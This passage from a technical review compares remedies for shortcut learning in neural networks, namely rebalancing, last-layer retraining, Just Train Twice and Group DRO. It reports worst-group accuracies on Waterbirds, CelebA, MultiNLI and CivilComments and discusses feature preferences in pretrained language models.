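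Rebalancing makes no assumption about the order in which a network learns features, but it requires a training set that contains exceptions to the shortcut, and we have to know which pictures they are. It can also discard most of the data. The standard Waterbirds training set has 4,795 pictures, and the smallest of its four groups has 56. Cutting the other groups to that size leaves 224 pictures, less than 5% of the total. With so few examples, a network may have to depend on features it learned in pretraining.

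### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues propose deep feature reweighting, which changes only a network's output layer. They train the network in the ordinary way, discard its output layer, and fit a new one on a small dataset in which all groups are equally large. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the method's main assumption is that ordinary training learns the features well and independently. If it does, the new output layer only has to weight them differently.

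The results on composite pictures of digits and harder images indicate when this assumption holds. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, Kirichenko and colleagues could decode the harder image almost as well as a network trained only on the harder images could recognize it. When the digit agreed in every picture, decoding failed only for the hardest images, the cars and trucks. The remedy is therefore least reliable when the features are equally predictive and differ greatly in complexity.

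The XOR model supports the same conclusion. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that last-layer retraining works by giving more weight to the units that learn XOR. When exceptions are very rare, no such units form, so a new output layer has little to use.

Retraining the last layer also partly reduced the preference for texture. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on pictures with randomized textures raised its share of shape answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81% from training the whole network on such pictures. Whether the hidden layers could change made little difference when texture remained predictive in some of the pictures. On a mixture of ordinary and randomized pictures, training the whole network gave 34.7% and retraining the last layer gave 30.6%.

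### Upweighting early errors

Both rebalancing and last-layer retraining need pictures whose groups are known. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, look for the exceptions automatically. They train a first network for a limited number of steps and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network on the same data with each of these examples repeated several times. If exceptions make up 5% of the data and the first network gets exactly those wrong, including each of them 19 times balances the two groups.

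The method assumes that the first network learns the shortcut before the core feature, and that its training stops before it learns or memorizes the exceptions. The second condition can fail in a large network. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that the first stage can fail if the network overfits the training data. The linear model of Puli and colleagues classified every exception correctly by memorizing its noise. By the end of training, it would produce no errors to upweight.

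Stopping too early is also a problem, because LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first network has to train at least until the shortcut dominates, or its errors may have little to do with the minority groups. In the failure case of Lim and colleagues, the network began by classifying every bird as a landbird, so its early errors would have been all the waterbirds, about 95% of which appeared over water. Repeating those pictures would balance the classes but leave most of the waterbirds over water. That network started from random weights, whereas Just Train Twice normally starts from pretrained weights on image benchmarks.

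The XOR model suggests that the two remedies should work in different situations. When exceptions are rare, the network eventually gets nearly all of them wrong and nearly everything else right. This is ideal for Just Train Twice, which trains all layers of a second network, but bad for last-layer retraining. When exceptions are common enough for the network to learn both features, last-layer retraining may work well and Just Train Twice poorly. If there are no exceptions, Just Train Twice has nothing to upweight.

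### Worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues collected the worst-group accuracies of several remedies. Group DRO, the last method in the table, repeatedly gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. All the remedies use a validation set with known groups, at least to choose their settings.

| Method | Groups known in training set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
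|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Balanced subset | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | Not reported |
| Last-layer retraining | No | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

These figures help compare what the remedies assume, but they don't show how the methods rank against newer ones. The gains over ordinary training are also uncertain, because Puli and colleagues reached 73% on CelebA just by tuning ordinary training.

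Last-layer retraining did about as well as Group DRO on both image datasets without changing the hidden layers. On these benchmarks, the networks had already learned enough about the birds and the hair, and most of the problem was how the output layer weighted the features. Pretraining probably contributed, since all the image networks compared had started from ImageNet weights. Last-layer retraining also had an advantage over Just Train Twice because it fitted weights to the validation images, which Just Train Twice used only to choose settings.

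The remedies lowered accuracy where the shortcut still held. On Waterbirds, average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, was 98.1% after ordinary training and 94.2% after last-layer retraining. Liu and colleagues report a similar trade-off for Just Train Twice, which raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over the four datasets but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

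### Pretrained language models

The last two datasets in the table contain text, and the network was BERT, a pretrained transformer. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which is more common in contradictions. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. Nobody matched the predictivity of the shortcut and the intended feature in these datasets, so the low accuracy of ordinary training doesn't by itself establish a preference for the more available feature.

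Two older studies tested such preferences more directly. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on sentences in which a surface feature, such as the presence of a particular word, and a grammatical feature both predicted the label perfectly. When tested on sentences where the two features predicted different labels, models pretrained on more text were more likely to follow the grammatical feature. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found that a model's use of a feature depended on how much more easily a decoder could extract it from the pretrained model than the competing feature, and on how many training examples had features that predicted different labels.

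Both findings resemble the effect of pretraining on dogs and cats, where earlier learning made the intended feature more available. But BERT and RoBERTa use attention layers and GELU units and were pretrained on large amounts of text, so their preferences can't confirm or refute an explanation based on the ReLU.
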